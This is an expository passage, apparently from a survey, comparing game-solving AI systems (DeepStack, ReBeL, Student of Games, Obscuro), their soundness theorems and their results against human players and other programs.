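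DeepStack groups similar hands into 1,000 *buckets* and gives its network the total probability of each bucket instead of the probability of each hand. The network has 1,000 inputs per player, plus one for the pot size. This grouping loses information. Hopner and Loza Mencía (2018), in *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, tried several ways of encoding ranges, using 300,000 solved situations of their own. Supplying the probabilities of all 1,326 hands directly roughly halved the network's error on new situations, compared with DeepStack's type of buckets.

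Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on 10 million random poker situations with four face-up cards and 1 million with three. They also generated the ranges randomly, using a procedure that sorts the hands by strength, divides them into a weaker and a stronger half, and splits the total probability between the halves at random. It repeats this within each half until every hand has its own probability. With four hands, for example, it might give 0.7 to the weaker pair and 0.3 to the stronger, then split the 0.7 into 0.1 and 0.6.

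Many ranges produced this way would never come up in sensible play. But CFR goes through odd strategies as it approaches equilibrium, as when A stopped bluffing altogether in an early round of the three-card game, and the network has to give reasonable values for those ranges too. It therefore learns how much each hand would be worth if the players had a given pair of ranges. It uses no records of human games and doesn't learn which hands people tend to hold after a given series of bets.

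### What the soundness theorem covers

Moravčík and colleagues prove that DeepStack's method comes as close as desired to equilibrium play if its value estimates are accurate enough and it computes for long enough. If the network's error is less than ε and each re-solve uses T rounds of CFR, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. A more detailed version of the theorem shows that the bound also grows with the number of re-solves, because each one can add a little error.

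The program that played poker did not meet the conditions of this theorem. To act at the speed of a human player, it considered only folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet and betting all its chips. This reduced each re-solve to about 10 million decision points, which one graphics card could handle in under five seconds. But Moravčík and colleagues write that it also "voids the soundness property". If the solver leaves out an action that is good for the opponent, such as the 4-chip bet in the three-card game, it sets the limits too low, and the theorem does not bound the resulting loss.

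DeepStack also departed from the theorem in how it set the limits. The theorem calls for the values the opponent could earn by playing as well as possible against DeepStack, but DeepStack used the values from its self-play calculation, in which the simulated opponent plays slightly worse than that. Moravčík and colleagues had no proof that this was safe, but in preliminary tests on smaller games it usually produced strategies that were harder to exploit. They suggest that two errors partly cancel, since an inexact solution gives the best possible opponent a little too much and the self-play values are a little too low.

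The theorem shows why the design is reasonable and what more computing power would achieve, but we need tests to find out how exploitable the actual program was.

### The 2016 matches against professionals

In November and December 2016, DeepStack played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against 33 professional players from 17 countries. The researchers recruited them through the International Federation of Poker and asked each to play 3,000 games in four weeks, which 11 players finished. They offered the three best performers prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars.

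Over 44,852 games, DeepStack won an average of 492 *milli-big-blinds* per game. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a game, so DeepStack won about half a big blind per game on average. Professionals consider 50 milli-big-blinds per game a good margin, and a player who folded every game would lose 750 per game.

Luck has a large effect on such results, so the researchers reduced it with a statistical method that estimates how much each deal, and each of DeepStack's own random choices, changed the expected outcome. The adjusted average was 486 milli-big-blinds per game, with a margin of error of 40 instead of 220. Of the 11 players who finished, DeepStack beat 10 by a statistically significant amount. The remaining player had come out ahead by 515, but the adjusted estimate was a loss of 70, give or take 119.

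This was good evidence that DeepStack could beat capable human players, but it is less clear how capable they were. The participants described themselves as professionals when they registered. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) calls them "non-elite" and adds that DeepStack never defeated the best earlier programs. Brown and Sandholm weren't neutral, because they had built a rival program, Libratus, which beat four specialists in two-player poker in January 2017. But Zarick and colleagues, who include Brown, examined the published records and found that many of the human players' strategies were far from sound.

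Zarick and colleagues then rebuilt DeepStack and ran it for 150,000 games against Slumbot, a strong program that looks up its moves in a precomputed table. The rebuilt version lost by 63 milli-big-blinds per game, with a standard error of 40. This is weak evidence that DeepStack is worse than Slumbot, since a loss of this size could easily be chance and the copy may have differed from the original. Still, the result makes it hard to treat DeepStack's win over the professionals as proof of near-perfect play.

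The matches also show that a program can win heavily without studying its opponents. DeepStack's strategy was fixed, so the same cards and bets led to the same action probabilities against every opponent. It profited from the professionals' mistakes without having to identify them, because an equilibrium strategy earns more against some mistakes.

### Testing with a local best response

A program can beat many opponents and still have a weakness that nobody has found. Calculating the true exploitability of a strategy for no-limit Texas hold'em would take too long, so Moravčík and colleagues used *local best response* (LBR), a test from Lisý and Bowling's *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016).

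LBR is an opponent with full access to the tested program's action probabilities. It starts by treating every hand the program could hold as equally likely, and after each action it updates this range by Bayes' rule. It then picks the action with the highest expected value, assuming nobody will bet again after the program's next response. When LBR plays DeepStack, the range it calculates matches the one DeepStack stores for itself, apart from an adjustment for the cards in LBR's own hand.

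The table shows how much LBR won, in milli-big-blinds per game, when it could only fold or call and when it used the most successful of four sets of actions. A negative number means LBR lost. "Full Cards" is a precomputed strategy that distinguishes every hand but covers only two bet sizes. It played with half as many chips as the others.

| Program | LBR could only fold or call | LBR's best result |
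|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 3,302 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 |
| Full Cards | −424 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 |

Three of these programs had competed at a high level, yet LBR won more from each of them than it would have from a player who folded every game. LBR lost to DeepStack with every set of actions. This is strong evidence that DeepStack lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of earlier programs.

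This result doesn't show that DeepStack has no weaknesses. LBR's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more. Testing in a single setting can also mislead. Full Cards looked as solid as DeepStack until LBR could make bets that Full Cards wasn't built to handle. Lisý and Bowling found that LBR's winnings also depended on the setting when it faced a player who calls every bet regardless of the cards. The best possible opponent wins about 50 big blinds per game from this player. LBR won nothing when it could only fold or call. When it could also bet, it won 34, because it bet all its chips too early. It won 49 when it waited until the last two rounds to bet.

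LBR also lost to Zarick and colleagues' copy of DeepStack, by 536 milli-big-blinds per game. The same copy lost to Slumbot, although LBR had beaten an earlier version of Slumbot by more than 4,000 milli-big-blinds per game.

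## ReBeL learns values for belief states and samples one when it plays

DeepStack's developers trained its network on randomly generated ranges. ReBeL (Recursive Belief-based Learning) gets its training situations by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did to learn chess and Go. Brown and colleagues, who built ReBeL at Facebook AI Research, compare DeepStack's method to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random.

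During a match, DeepStack stores limits on the opponent's values, so it doesn't need to record the opponent's range. ReBeL stores no such limits and always searches from a complete PBS, which includes a range for the opponent even though the opponent's strategy is unknown.

### The training loop

In training, ReBeL controls both players, so it knows both strategies and can compute the PBS exactly. It starts from the opening PBS and repeats four steps until the game ends:

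1. It sets up a *subgame*, which is the rest of the game cut off after a limited number of actions. In poker the cut-off comes at the end of the current betting round.
2. It solves the subgame with a fixed number of iterations of CFR. In each iteration, it works out the PBS at every cut-off point from that iteration's strategies, and a neural network estimates what every hand is worth there.
3. It averages each hand's value at the starting PBS over all the iterations and stores the averages as a training example for the network.
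4. It picks one iteration at random, plays that iteration's strategies until it reaches a cut-off point, and starts again from the PBS there.

At first the network's estimates are useless. But searches near the end of the game reach the final payoffs and don't use the network, so their training examples are good from the start. Once the network has learned those values, the examples from one stage earlier become accurate, and so on back to the opening. Brown and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized network that stores the latest value of every PBS encountered. Its error is at most C/√T for any PBS that could come up in play, where T is the number of iterations and C depends on the game.

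The three-card game shows what the solver does in step 2. Suppose ReBeL searches only A's first action, and the network already gives exact values for the position after a bet. These are 4 for the ace and −2 for the queen if B should call, and 2 for both if B should fold. When the range is exactly 2/3 ace, calling and folding are equally good for B, so suppose the network gives the folding values.

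| Iteration | A bets the ace | A bets the queen | Probability of the ace after a bet | B's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | Call |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | Fold |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | Fold |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Call |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | Fold |
| 6 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.57 | Call |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | Fold |
| 8 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.59 | Call |

Over these eight iterations, the ace is worth an average of 2.9 chips to A and the queen −0.4. ReBeL would store these two numbers, along with a value for B's king. With more iterations, the averages for the ace and queen approach their equilibrium values of 3 and 0.

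The table also shows why ReBeL continues from a random iteration in step 4. In iteration 2 the solver needs hand values for a range that contains only the ace, although no such range arises in equilibrium. If training always continued from the final strategy, the network would rarely be trained on such ranges. To widen the coverage further, one of the players acts at random a quarter of the time. The random action affects which public state comes next, but ReBeL still computes the ranges there from the iteration's strategies.

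For poker, Brown and colleagues added a second network that learns strategies. The solver starts from these strategies, which saves it about 15 iterations. They used 90 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate the training games. ReBeL considers at most nine actions at each decision, and if an opponent bets some other amount, it adds that bet to the subgame. Unlike DeepStack, it doesn't group hands into buckets.

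### Why self-play matters

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of self-play in turn endgame hold'em, a version of no-limit Texas hold'em in which both players automatically check or call through the first two betting rounds. The game has roughly 2 × 10^11 information states, but they could still calculate exploitability for a fixed set of face-up cards and chips. With a network trained by self-play, ReBeL was about as hard to exploit as a strategy from 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Leading poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. They report that a network trained on random PBSs instead "fails to learn anything valuable".

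One likely reason is that random ranges over 1,326 hands are too similar. If each hand gets its own random probability, the stronger half of the hands will nearly always have about half of the total probability. Real betting produces lopsided ranges because players bet more often with some hands than with others.

In the experiment, Brown and colleagues compared self-play with training on uniformly random ranges without buckets. DeepStack's developers had designed their random procedure to produce lopsided ranges, and they used buckets to make the learning problem smaller. The experiment therefore doesn't show that DeepStack's network learned nothing, but it suggests that self-play can replace the expert knowledge that went into DeepStack's training data.

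### Unsafe search

During a match, ReBeL no longer controls both players. An obvious solution, which researchers call *unsafe search*, is to compute an equilibrium strategy for the opponent, assume the opponent has followed it, and look for the best reply to the resulting range.

Brown and colleagues show how unsafe search fails in modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a win counts double if either player chose scissors. Player 1 has made a hidden choice and ReBeL is player 2. After many iterations, ReBeL's solver computes player 1's strategy as 0.4001 rock, 0.3999 paper and 0.2 scissors, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. Always playing paper against that strategy earns an average of 0.0001 points, and unsafe search chooses to do this in the example. An opponent who knows the method then plays scissors and wins 2 points every time.

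Rock also earns 0.0001 points against this range, so the solver might choose rock or a mixture of rock and paper instead. But any strategy that leaves out scissors loses at least 0.4 points per game to the best opponent.

In the three-card game, unsafe search can fail even with a perfect range. When A holds the ace with probability 2/3, B is indifferent between calling and folding, so a solver that starts from this PBS may return always calling or always folding instead of calling half the time. Either of those fixed strategies would let A average 2 chips instead of 1.5.

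With a small error in the range, B is no longer indifferent. The solver's strategy for B is to call every time if the range is 0.66 ace and to fold every time if it is 0.67. DeepStack avoids this problem because its limits allow only one calling rate.

Brown and colleagues wanted to avoid such limits. They argue that these limits complicate search and make programs play worse in practice. They also argue that all earlier search-based programs for these games, including DeepStack, used unsafe search at least some of the time. Safe methods could also lead ReBeL into PBSs that did not occur in training, where its network might be unreliable.

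### Choosing an iteration at random

During a match, ReBeL runs its training loop without the random exploratory actions. It solves the subgame, picks one of the solver's iterations at random, and assumes that all players are following the strategies from that iteration. It also uses those strategies to choose its own actions and compute the next PBS.

Suppose ReBeL plays B in the three-card game and runs the eight iterations in the table. If it picks iteration 2, it assumes A never bluffs, so it treats a bet as proof of the ace and folds. If it picks iteration 4, it assumes A bets every queen, so it puts the probability of the ace at 1/2 and calls. B calls in four of the eight iterations, so an opponent who knows the method but not the random choice faces a call half the time and can't average more than 1.5 chips.

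The strategy ReBeL uses in a single game doesn't have to be an equilibrium strategy. In modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, ReBeL may play rock with certainty in a particular game, as long as it does so in 40% of games.

A program has to make a new choice of iteration in every game and hide it from the opponent. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a program that breaks this rule. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails and wins if player 2 makes the same choice. Before player 2 chooses, a public random event puts the game in one of two situations. Player 2 is safe if its probabilities of heads in the two situations average one half, so always playing heads in one and tails in the other is an equilibrium strategy.

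The program plays heads in whichever situation comes up first, plays tails in the other, and stores both choices. Anyone who queries it in both situations will get an equilibrium strategy. But it always plays heads in its first game, so player 1 can win that game by choosing heads. Šustr and colleagues therefore propose judging such programs by their average winnings over repeated games against an opponent who knows the algorithm.

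In its match against a professional, ReBeL saved time by reusing solutions it had computed for the first betting round. Reusing them is harmless if ReBeL picks a new iteration each time. If it also reused the choice of iteration, an opponent who played it often could learn to predict it.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Brown and colleagues' Theorem 3 applies to two-player zero-sum games under these conditions:

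- The network's error is at most δ for every PBS at a cut-off point.
- ReBeL's own training loop has trained the network to convergence.
- Each search uses T iterations of CFR.
- ReBeL takes no exploratory random actions during play.

ReBeL's play is then, in expectation, an *ε-equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, with

ε = C₁δ + C₂/√T

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. The published formula also multiplies the second term by δ, but this looks like a slip. It would mean that a perfect network guarantees exact equilibrium play after a single iteration of CFR, and the earlier steps of the proof contain no such factor.

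The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In the last subgame, no values need to be estimated, and CFR's average strategy is close to equilibrium. Following one randomly chosen iteration produces each action with the same probability as following the average strategy, so it is equally safe. The proof then repeats this reasoning for each earlier stage, and each repetition adds a little error.

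The theorem doesn't cover the program that played poker. That program used CFR-AVG, a variant of the solver that computes the PBS at each cut-off point from the average of all the strategies so far. The average changes less from one iteration to the next, so the network has fewer kinds of range to learn. Brown and colleagues prove that CFR-AVG is sound, but they sped it up with a change they could not prove safe. The faster version approached equilibrium in turn endgame hold'em with every combination of bets, chips and starting ranges they tried.

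### The match between training and play

ReBeL's own loop must train its network, and critics have focused on the consequences of this requirement. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis by one of DeepStack's developers, describes ReBeL's method as unsafe search combined with a strong assumption that the strategy ReBeL finds during play matches the one that produced the network's values. ReBeL therefore can't search further ahead or for longer in a match than it did in training, although chess programs routinely benefit from doing so.

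The match matters when B can equally well call or fold, as in iterations 3, 5 and 7, where the ace has probability 2/3. The network gave the values for folding. If a different solver, or the same one running for longer, chose calling in these ties, each of its replies would still be optimal for the range it was given, but B would call in seven of the eight iterations. A could then stop bluffing and average 1.875 chips. With more iterations, B would come close to calling every time.

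Brown and colleagues write that their method works however the value network was trained, and so could be used in DeepStack. The example suggests that this claim is too broad, because a network trained in another way can give correct hand values for one equilibrium while the search during play finds another. Schmid and colleagues impose a similar requirement on Student of Games, whose searches must not compute parts of two different optimal strategies, but they enforce it with a form of safe re-solving.

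Sokota and colleagues, who include ReBeL's first author, list four drawbacks of choosing an iteration at random:

- ReBeL has to follow the chosen strategy to the end of the subgame and can't search again after each action.
- It needs a solver that minimizes regret, such as CFR.
- A tiny change in the PBS can completely change its strategy, as with the jump from calling to folding between 0.66 and 0.67.
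- It has to use as many iterations in play as in training.

They also criticize DeepStack's approach, because its strategy can jump in the same way when the stored limits change and because it must estimate those limits separately. Their remedy, a small bonus for randomness, avoids these problems in theory. They tested it only on modified Rock-Paper-Scissors and Kuhn poker, so it is unclear how well it would work in a program of ReBeL's size. None of these criticisms shows that Theorem 3 is false when its conditions hold.

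### The belief that ReBeL samples

In the three-card example, ReBeL can treat the same bet from the same opponent as proof of an ace in one game and as no evidence in the next. The difference comes only from the random choice of iteration. The probability ReBeL gives the ace in either game is therefore not its estimate of how often that opponent bluffs, whereas a person who calls a bet usually has some idea of how likely a bluff is.

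ReBeL still uses public actions to update its range, but when A bets, it uses a bluffing rate taken from its own solution. Like DeepStack, it therefore calls half the time even against an opponent who bets every queen, although it would earn more by calling every time. This is why Sokota and colleagues refer to the "fictitious beliefs that ReBeL uses".

The variation is probably smaller in the poker program, which computes its ranges from average strategies and gives later iterations more weight. Brown and colleagues note that with the original solver, the range in a single iteration could be anything, even when the average over all iterations is close to equilibrium. The guarantee applies to ReBeL's play averaged over its random choices, and doesn't require any sampled range to match the cards the opponent tends to hold.

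### Results in poker and Liar's Dice

ReBeL played 7,500 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Dong Kim, a specialist who lost the least of the four professionals who played Libratus in 2017. Kim played from home, in up to four games at once, and earned between $0.75 and $2 per hand depending on his results.

After a correction for luck, ReBeL won by 165 milli-big-blinds per game, with a standard error of 69. The uncorrected margin was 358, with a standard error of 188. The corrected figure is strong evidence that ReBeL was ahead, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 300, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both figures come from games against a single opponent.

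The table shows winnings in milli-big-blinds per game, with one standard error. Modicum is an earlier program by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, and BabyTartanian8 won the 2016 computer poker competition.

| Program | Against Slumbot | Against BabyTartanian8 | Against LBR | Against top professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | – | – | 383 ± 112 | – |
| Libratus | – | 63 ± 14 | – | 147 ± 39 |
| Modicum | 11 ± 5 | 6 ± 3 | – | – |
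| ReBeL | 45 ± 5 | 9 ± 4 | 881 ± 94 | 165 ± 69 |

Libratus's last figure combines its results against all four professionals. Against Kim alone it won by 29, with an estimated standard error of 78, so we can't tell from these results which program was stronger against him. Libratus beat BabyTartanian8 by a much larger margin than ReBeL did.

In the LBR column, LBR must call for the first two betting rounds. LBR gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so ReBeL's larger win against LBR doesn't prove it is less exploitable than DeepStack.

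Brown and colleagues also trained a poker program with CFR-D, a solver that the theorem does cover. This program beat Slumbot by 39 ± 6 but lost to BabyTartanian8 by 10 ± 3. The unproven shortcut therefore seems to have made the difference between a narrow loss and a narrow win against BabyTartanian8.

The Liar's Dice results test the theory more directly. Two players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher and higher claims about how many dice show a given face, until one challenges the other's claim. In small versions of the game, exploitability can be calculated exactly. Brown and colleagues ran ReBeL with CFR-D, searching two actions ahead with 1,024 iterations, and averaged its strategies over 1,024 playthroughs. They compared the exploitability of the averaged strategy with that of CFR run on the whole game for the same number of iterations.

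| Dice per player | ReBeL | CFR on the whole game |
|---|---|---|
| One die with 4 faces | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| One die with 5 faces | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| One die with 6 faces | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| Two dice with 3 faces | 0.017 | 0.002 |

ReBeL's figures are upper bounds, because averaging a limited number of playthroughs adds some error. These low figures support the claim that ReBeL's average play is close to equilibrium, although CFR on the whole game does roughly ten times better. Unlike CFR, ReBeL can also handle games too large to solve in full.

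Brown and colleagues released their code for Liar's Dice but not for poker, partly because players could have used the poker program to cheat.

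## Student of Games and later systems for larger games

Brown and colleagues tested ReBeL on poker and Liar's Dice. Student of Games uses the same algorithm to play poker, chess, Go and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive around London. Several of DeepStack's developers worked on Student of Games, which keeps DeepStack's re-solving and is trained by self-play, like ReBeL. Its search goes deeper along promising lines of play, instead of to a fixed depth as in both earlier programs.

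### A search tree that grows

DeepStack and ReBeL can stop looking ahead at the end of a betting round. Chess has no such natural stopping point, and a program that examined every line to the same depth would spend most of its time on bad moves. Student of Games uses *growing-tree CFR* (GT-CFR) instead. The search starts with the current PBS and the public states one action later, then alternates between two phases:

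1. *Regret update.* The program runs CFR on the tree as it stands, with a neural network estimating hand values at the edge, as in DeepStack and ReBeL.
2. *Expansion.* The program simulates a course of play. It draws private information from the ranges, chooses actions until it reaches a public state outside the tree, and adds that state.

In these simulations, half the weight on each action comes from CFR's average strategy. The other half comes from a formula used in the Go program AlphaGo. This formula favours actions that have done well so far and actions that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

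Suppose Student of Games plays A in the three-card game. At first the tree contains A's decision and the states after a check and after a bet, and the network supplies the values after a bet. In a simulation, A might hold the queen and bet, and B might call. The program then adds B's replies to the tree, and CFR uses the real payoffs from then on.

In games with hidden information, the program adds every available action to the search tree at once. In chess and Go, it adds one at a time, starting with the one the network ranks highest, because players of those games never need to choose between actions at random. Adding one action at a time in the three-card game would give A the wrong bluffing strategy. If the tree contained only B's fold, A would always bluff with a queen, and if it contained only B's call, A would never bluff.

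The network takes a PBS and returns a value for every information state of both players and a suggested strategy for every information state of the player to move. Before A acts, it returns values for the ace, queen and king, and probabilities of betting for the ace and the queen. The suggested strategies only guide the expansion, and CFR computes the probabilities that Student of Games actually plays.

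Schmid and colleagues vary the balance between expansions and regret updates from game to game. In poker, each search makes 10 expansions and runs 100 regret updates for each one. In their largest Go searches, the program makes 16,000 expansions and updates regrets once for every ten expansions.

### Sound self-play

In training, Student of Games plays both sides and runs a new search at every decision. These searches could follow different equilibria, so it re-solves during training as it does in a match, using the limits from one search to constrain the next. Schmid and colleagues call this *sound self-play*.

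Each search queries the network about many PBSs. The program queues a sample of these queries, and a separate process solves each one with a fresh GT-CFR search. The resulting hand values become training examples for the network. These extra searches also query the network, and in poker about one new query joins the queue for every ten solved. The network therefore learns about the unusual ranges that come up inside searches. DeepStack's training covered such ranges by using random ones, and ReBeL's by continuing from a random iteration of the search. The network learns its strategy suggestions from the strategies computed for the states reached in each game.

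The searches that solve queued PBSs start with fixed ranges for both players. In a match, the program has no fixed range for its opponent, so it uses its own range and limits on the opponent's values, as DeepStack does.

### Re-solving from an earlier state

DeepStack can always find the limits it needs in its last search, because poker players generally take turns and everyone sees every action. In other games, the current public state may lie outside the previous search tree. Student of Games then goes back to the nearest earlier state in that tree, where it has its own range and the opponent's limits. It builds a single branch from there to the current state, leaves the actions that nobody took as end points for the network to evaluate, and expands the tree only below the current state.

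For example, if Student of Games plays B and A has just bet, the new tree might start before A's bet. The solver then recomputes how often A would bet with each card, and these frequencies determine A's range at B's decision.

As in DeepStack, the opponent's choices in the gadget game produce a range. Student of Games averages this range with the opponent's range from the previous search, giving each a weight of 0.5.

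To model this in the three-card game, suppose A's hand comes from the earlier range half the time, and A must then play on. The other half of the time, A gets either card with equal probability and may stop. B's best calling rate is then 1/2 whenever the earlier range puts the probability of the ace between 1/2 and 1. If A always bets the ace, this covers every bluffing rate strictly between 0 and 1. With DeepStack's aggressive weight of 0.9, B called at the right rate only when that probability was between about 0.65 and 0.70. The lower weight makes a bad estimate much less dangerous here, although Schmid and colleagues justify the mixture by its results in practice and don't prove that it is safe.

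### What the guarantee requires

For a program that re-solves D times in a game, Schmid and colleagues prove that exploitability is at most

(5D + 2) × (Fε + NU√(K/T))

where ε is the error in the network's values and T is the number of GT-CFR iterations in each search. F and N limit the size of the tree's edge and interior, K is the largest number of actions in any information state, and U is the largest difference in value between two strategies. The bound has the same general form as DeepStack's.

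Schmid and colleagues also prove that setting the limits from self-play values, as DeepStack did without a proof, adds only a bounded error.

They also changed how they measure the network's error. When A's range is 0.66 ace, B's only optimal reply is to call every time, which makes the ace worth 4 and the queen −2. A network that returned 3 and 0, the values when B calls half the time, would be off by 3 chips in total under DeepStack's measure. Yet B loses only 0.02 chips by calling half the time against this range. The new measure is how close the network's values are to those of some nearly optimal strategy, so this network is very accurate under it. The exact values also jump between 0.66 and 0.67, which makes them hard to learn, and the new measure avoids this problem.

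Student of Games' guarantee covers any sufficiently accurate network, however long the search runs. Unlike ReBeL's, it doesn't require the search in a match to work as it did in training. Schmid and colleagues used this freedom to train the chess program with 400 expansions per search and test it with up to 60,000. In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, they trained with 100 expansions per search, and exploitability fell when they allowed more during play.

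The theorem doesn't establish how accurate the trained network is. In poker, the program also considers only one bet size, which it picks at random between half the pot and the whole pot at the start of each hand, so the bound doesn't cover opponents who use other sizes.

Results in small games show why the search needs a method like CFR. In Leduc hold'em, Schmid and colleagues tested a popular search method that samples the hidden cards and aggregates the results by information state. Its exploitability never fell below 465 milli-big-blinds per hand. The exploitability of a deep Q-network trained by self-play settled at about 900.

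### The fugitive who knows where he is

In Scotland Yard, the detectives have 24 rounds to catch the fugitive, Mr. X, who moves between 199 stations by taxi, bus or underground. They see which transport he uses but see his position only in certain rounds. Everyone can see the detectives. The network's input for this game therefore contains a single probability for the detectives' positions, which is always 1, and 199 probabilities for Mr. X's.

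Mr. X knows where every piece is, but when Student of Games plays as Mr. X, it still computes a range over his position. Suppose he appears at a station with taxi links to stations L, M and N, and his strategy is to go to L half the time and to M and N a quarter of the time each. He takes a taxi to M. The detectives see only that he took a taxi, so his range is 1/2 L, 1/4 M and 1/4 N. A detective then moves to L, and the game continues because Mr. X isn't there. His range becomes 1/2 M and 1/2 N.

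Now suppose that only M has a bus stop. Taking a bus would reveal exactly where he had been, while taking another taxi would leave the detectives unsure. To compare these moves, the program has to work out where he could be from the detectives' point of view, even though it has his actual location.

In poker, the deal determines a player's two hidden cards, which stay the same for the whole hand, and every action is public. In Scotland Yard, Mr. X creates hidden information by moving, so his range can spread over more stations from round to round and then collapse to one when he reappears.

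### Chess and Go as a special case

In chess and Go, both players see everything, so each public state is compatible with exactly one information state per player, and every range is a single probability of 1. Student of Games still runs GT-CFR there, but its network takes the same inputs as AlphaZero, with none for beliefs.

This also saves work. The ranges never change, so the program evaluates each position once instead of after every regret update.

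### How well Student of Games plays

| Game | Opponent | Result for Student of Games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AlphaZero, both with 60,000 simulations | 172 Elo points weaker |
| Go | AlphaZero, both with 16,000 simulations | 1,169 Elo points weaker |
| Poker | Slumbot | Wins 7 ± 3 milli-big-blinds per hand |
| Poker | LBR, limited to folding and calling | Wins 434 ± 9 milli-big-blinds per hand |
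| Scotland Yard | PimBot with 10 million simulations | Wins 55% of games |

On the Elo scale, the standard rating scale in chess, a deficit of 172 points corresponds to an expected score of about 27%. In Go, Student of Games won only 2 of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero with 8,000 simulations. Schmid and colleagues trained both programs with similar computing resources. They suspect that AlphaZero's search is more efficient than CFR in games without hidden information, which would mean that Student of Games plays worse because its method is more general. Student of Games still rated more than 1,100 points above Pachi, an earlier Go program.

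The poker win is small but statistically significant. Schmid and colleagues describe the error margin of 3 as a 95% confidence interval in one place and as one standard error in another, but even if it is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13. ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 in its developers' own tests, and Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack by Zarick and colleagues, beat Slumbot by 176. The LBR result is weaker evidence than it looks, because LBR could only fold or call, and Full Cards, which is exploitable, also beat it easily under that restriction.

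Student of Games played PimBot at Scotland Yard 2,000 times, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for the result, and made only 400 expansions per search. PimBot was the strongest known program for the game but is a modest benchmark. It had won 34 of 50 games against the computer player in a Nintendo DS version, and it did no better against Student of Games with 10 million simulations than with 1 million.

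### The cost of listing every possibility

For each player, all three programs list every information state that the public record allows. The table shows how quickly these lists can grow. The last column gives the number of combinations of both players' hidden information.

| Game | What a player may be hiding | Possibilities for one player | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
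| Scotland Yard | Mr. X's station | Up to 199 | Up to 199 |
| Two-player Texas hold'em | Two cards | 1,326 | About 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | The arrangement of pieces | About 2 × 10⁹ in one constructed example | About 4 × 10¹⁸ |

Poker programs can avoid working through all 1.6 million combinations because the rules allow shortcuts in the calculation, but other games may not allow such shortcuts. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that listing the information states can require too much computation, and they suggest using a model to sample some of the possible states instead.

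In *Modeling Uncertainty*, Morenville and Piette (2025) represent the possibilities more compactly. For games with hidden pieces, their method stores the identities each piece could still have and the number of pieces of each kind. When a piece moves in Stratego, for example, it can't be a bomb or a flag, and ruling out those identities may narrow down what the other pieces could be. They compared agents that knew only what was possible with agents that also had estimated probabilities. In a small version of Stratego and in Goofspiel, a card-bidding game, the probabilities made almost no difference, with win rates between 50.1% and 50.9% over 1,000 games per pairing.

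This is not evidence that equilibrium search could work without ranges. The probabilities came from the arrangements that fitted the constraints and did not account for how a player would act with each one. After A's bet in the three-card game, such a method would give the ace and the queen equal probability whether A always bluffed or never did. The agents also sampled complete states and planned as if everything were visible.

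Another way to avoid the list is to do without search. DeepNash reached expert level in Stratego by learning a strategy in advance and, as Yu notes in *PokaiTrainer* (2026), doesn't search when it plays. It therefore doesn't need to construct a PBS during a game, but it has to find a good strategy entirely during training.

### Fog of War chess without the public list

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that plays this game without listing every position compatible with the public record.

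The full list would be enormous because it includes every position Obscuro can't rule out, every position the opponent couldn't rule out if any one of those were real, every position Obscuro couldn't rule out in any of those, and so on. Zhang and Sandholm show two quite different positions, each reached after both players have moved twice, that are nine such steps apart.

Obscuro cuts the chain short. Its search keeps two groups of positions:

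- positions that fit what Obscuro has seen;
- positions that the opponent might consider possible if one of those were real.

Obscuro may be able to rule out a position in the second group when the opponent can't. Such positions play the same role as the ace when A holds the queen, so the program needs to work out how it would have played in them. An earlier version of the method kept its old strategy fixed in these positions. Obscuro recalculates it, and scored 58% in 1,000 games against a copy that didn't recalculate.

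In one game, Obscuro, playing White, captured with its bishop on a square it had identified as defended by Black. White's queen had left its starting square, but Black couldn't see this. If the queen had still been there, it would have been defending the bishop, so Black couldn't recapture without risking its own queen.

Obscuro also leaves out part of the opponent's viewpoint within these two groups. It lists all the positions that fit its own observations, about 17,000 on average, but searches from a sample of only a few hundred. If a sampled position wasn't in the previous search, Obscuro assumes the opponent can see the whole board there. The opponent's uncertainty therefore enters the search only through positions carried over from the previous move.

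At the edge of the search, Obscuro stops using ranges. It scores each position with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program, as if both players could see everything. The modified Rock-Paper-Scissors example showed how this can fail, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge the problem. Their method of shortening the list also has no worst-case guarantee, because a discarded position can affect the best move. They argue that it usually works well and that an exact method would be impossible to run.

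The results support the practical part of that argument. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and beat the top-ranked human player by 16 games to 4, using a desktop computer. Like the poker programs, it aims for equilibrium play and does not try to model a particular opponent.

### PokaiTrainer's one-sided belief state

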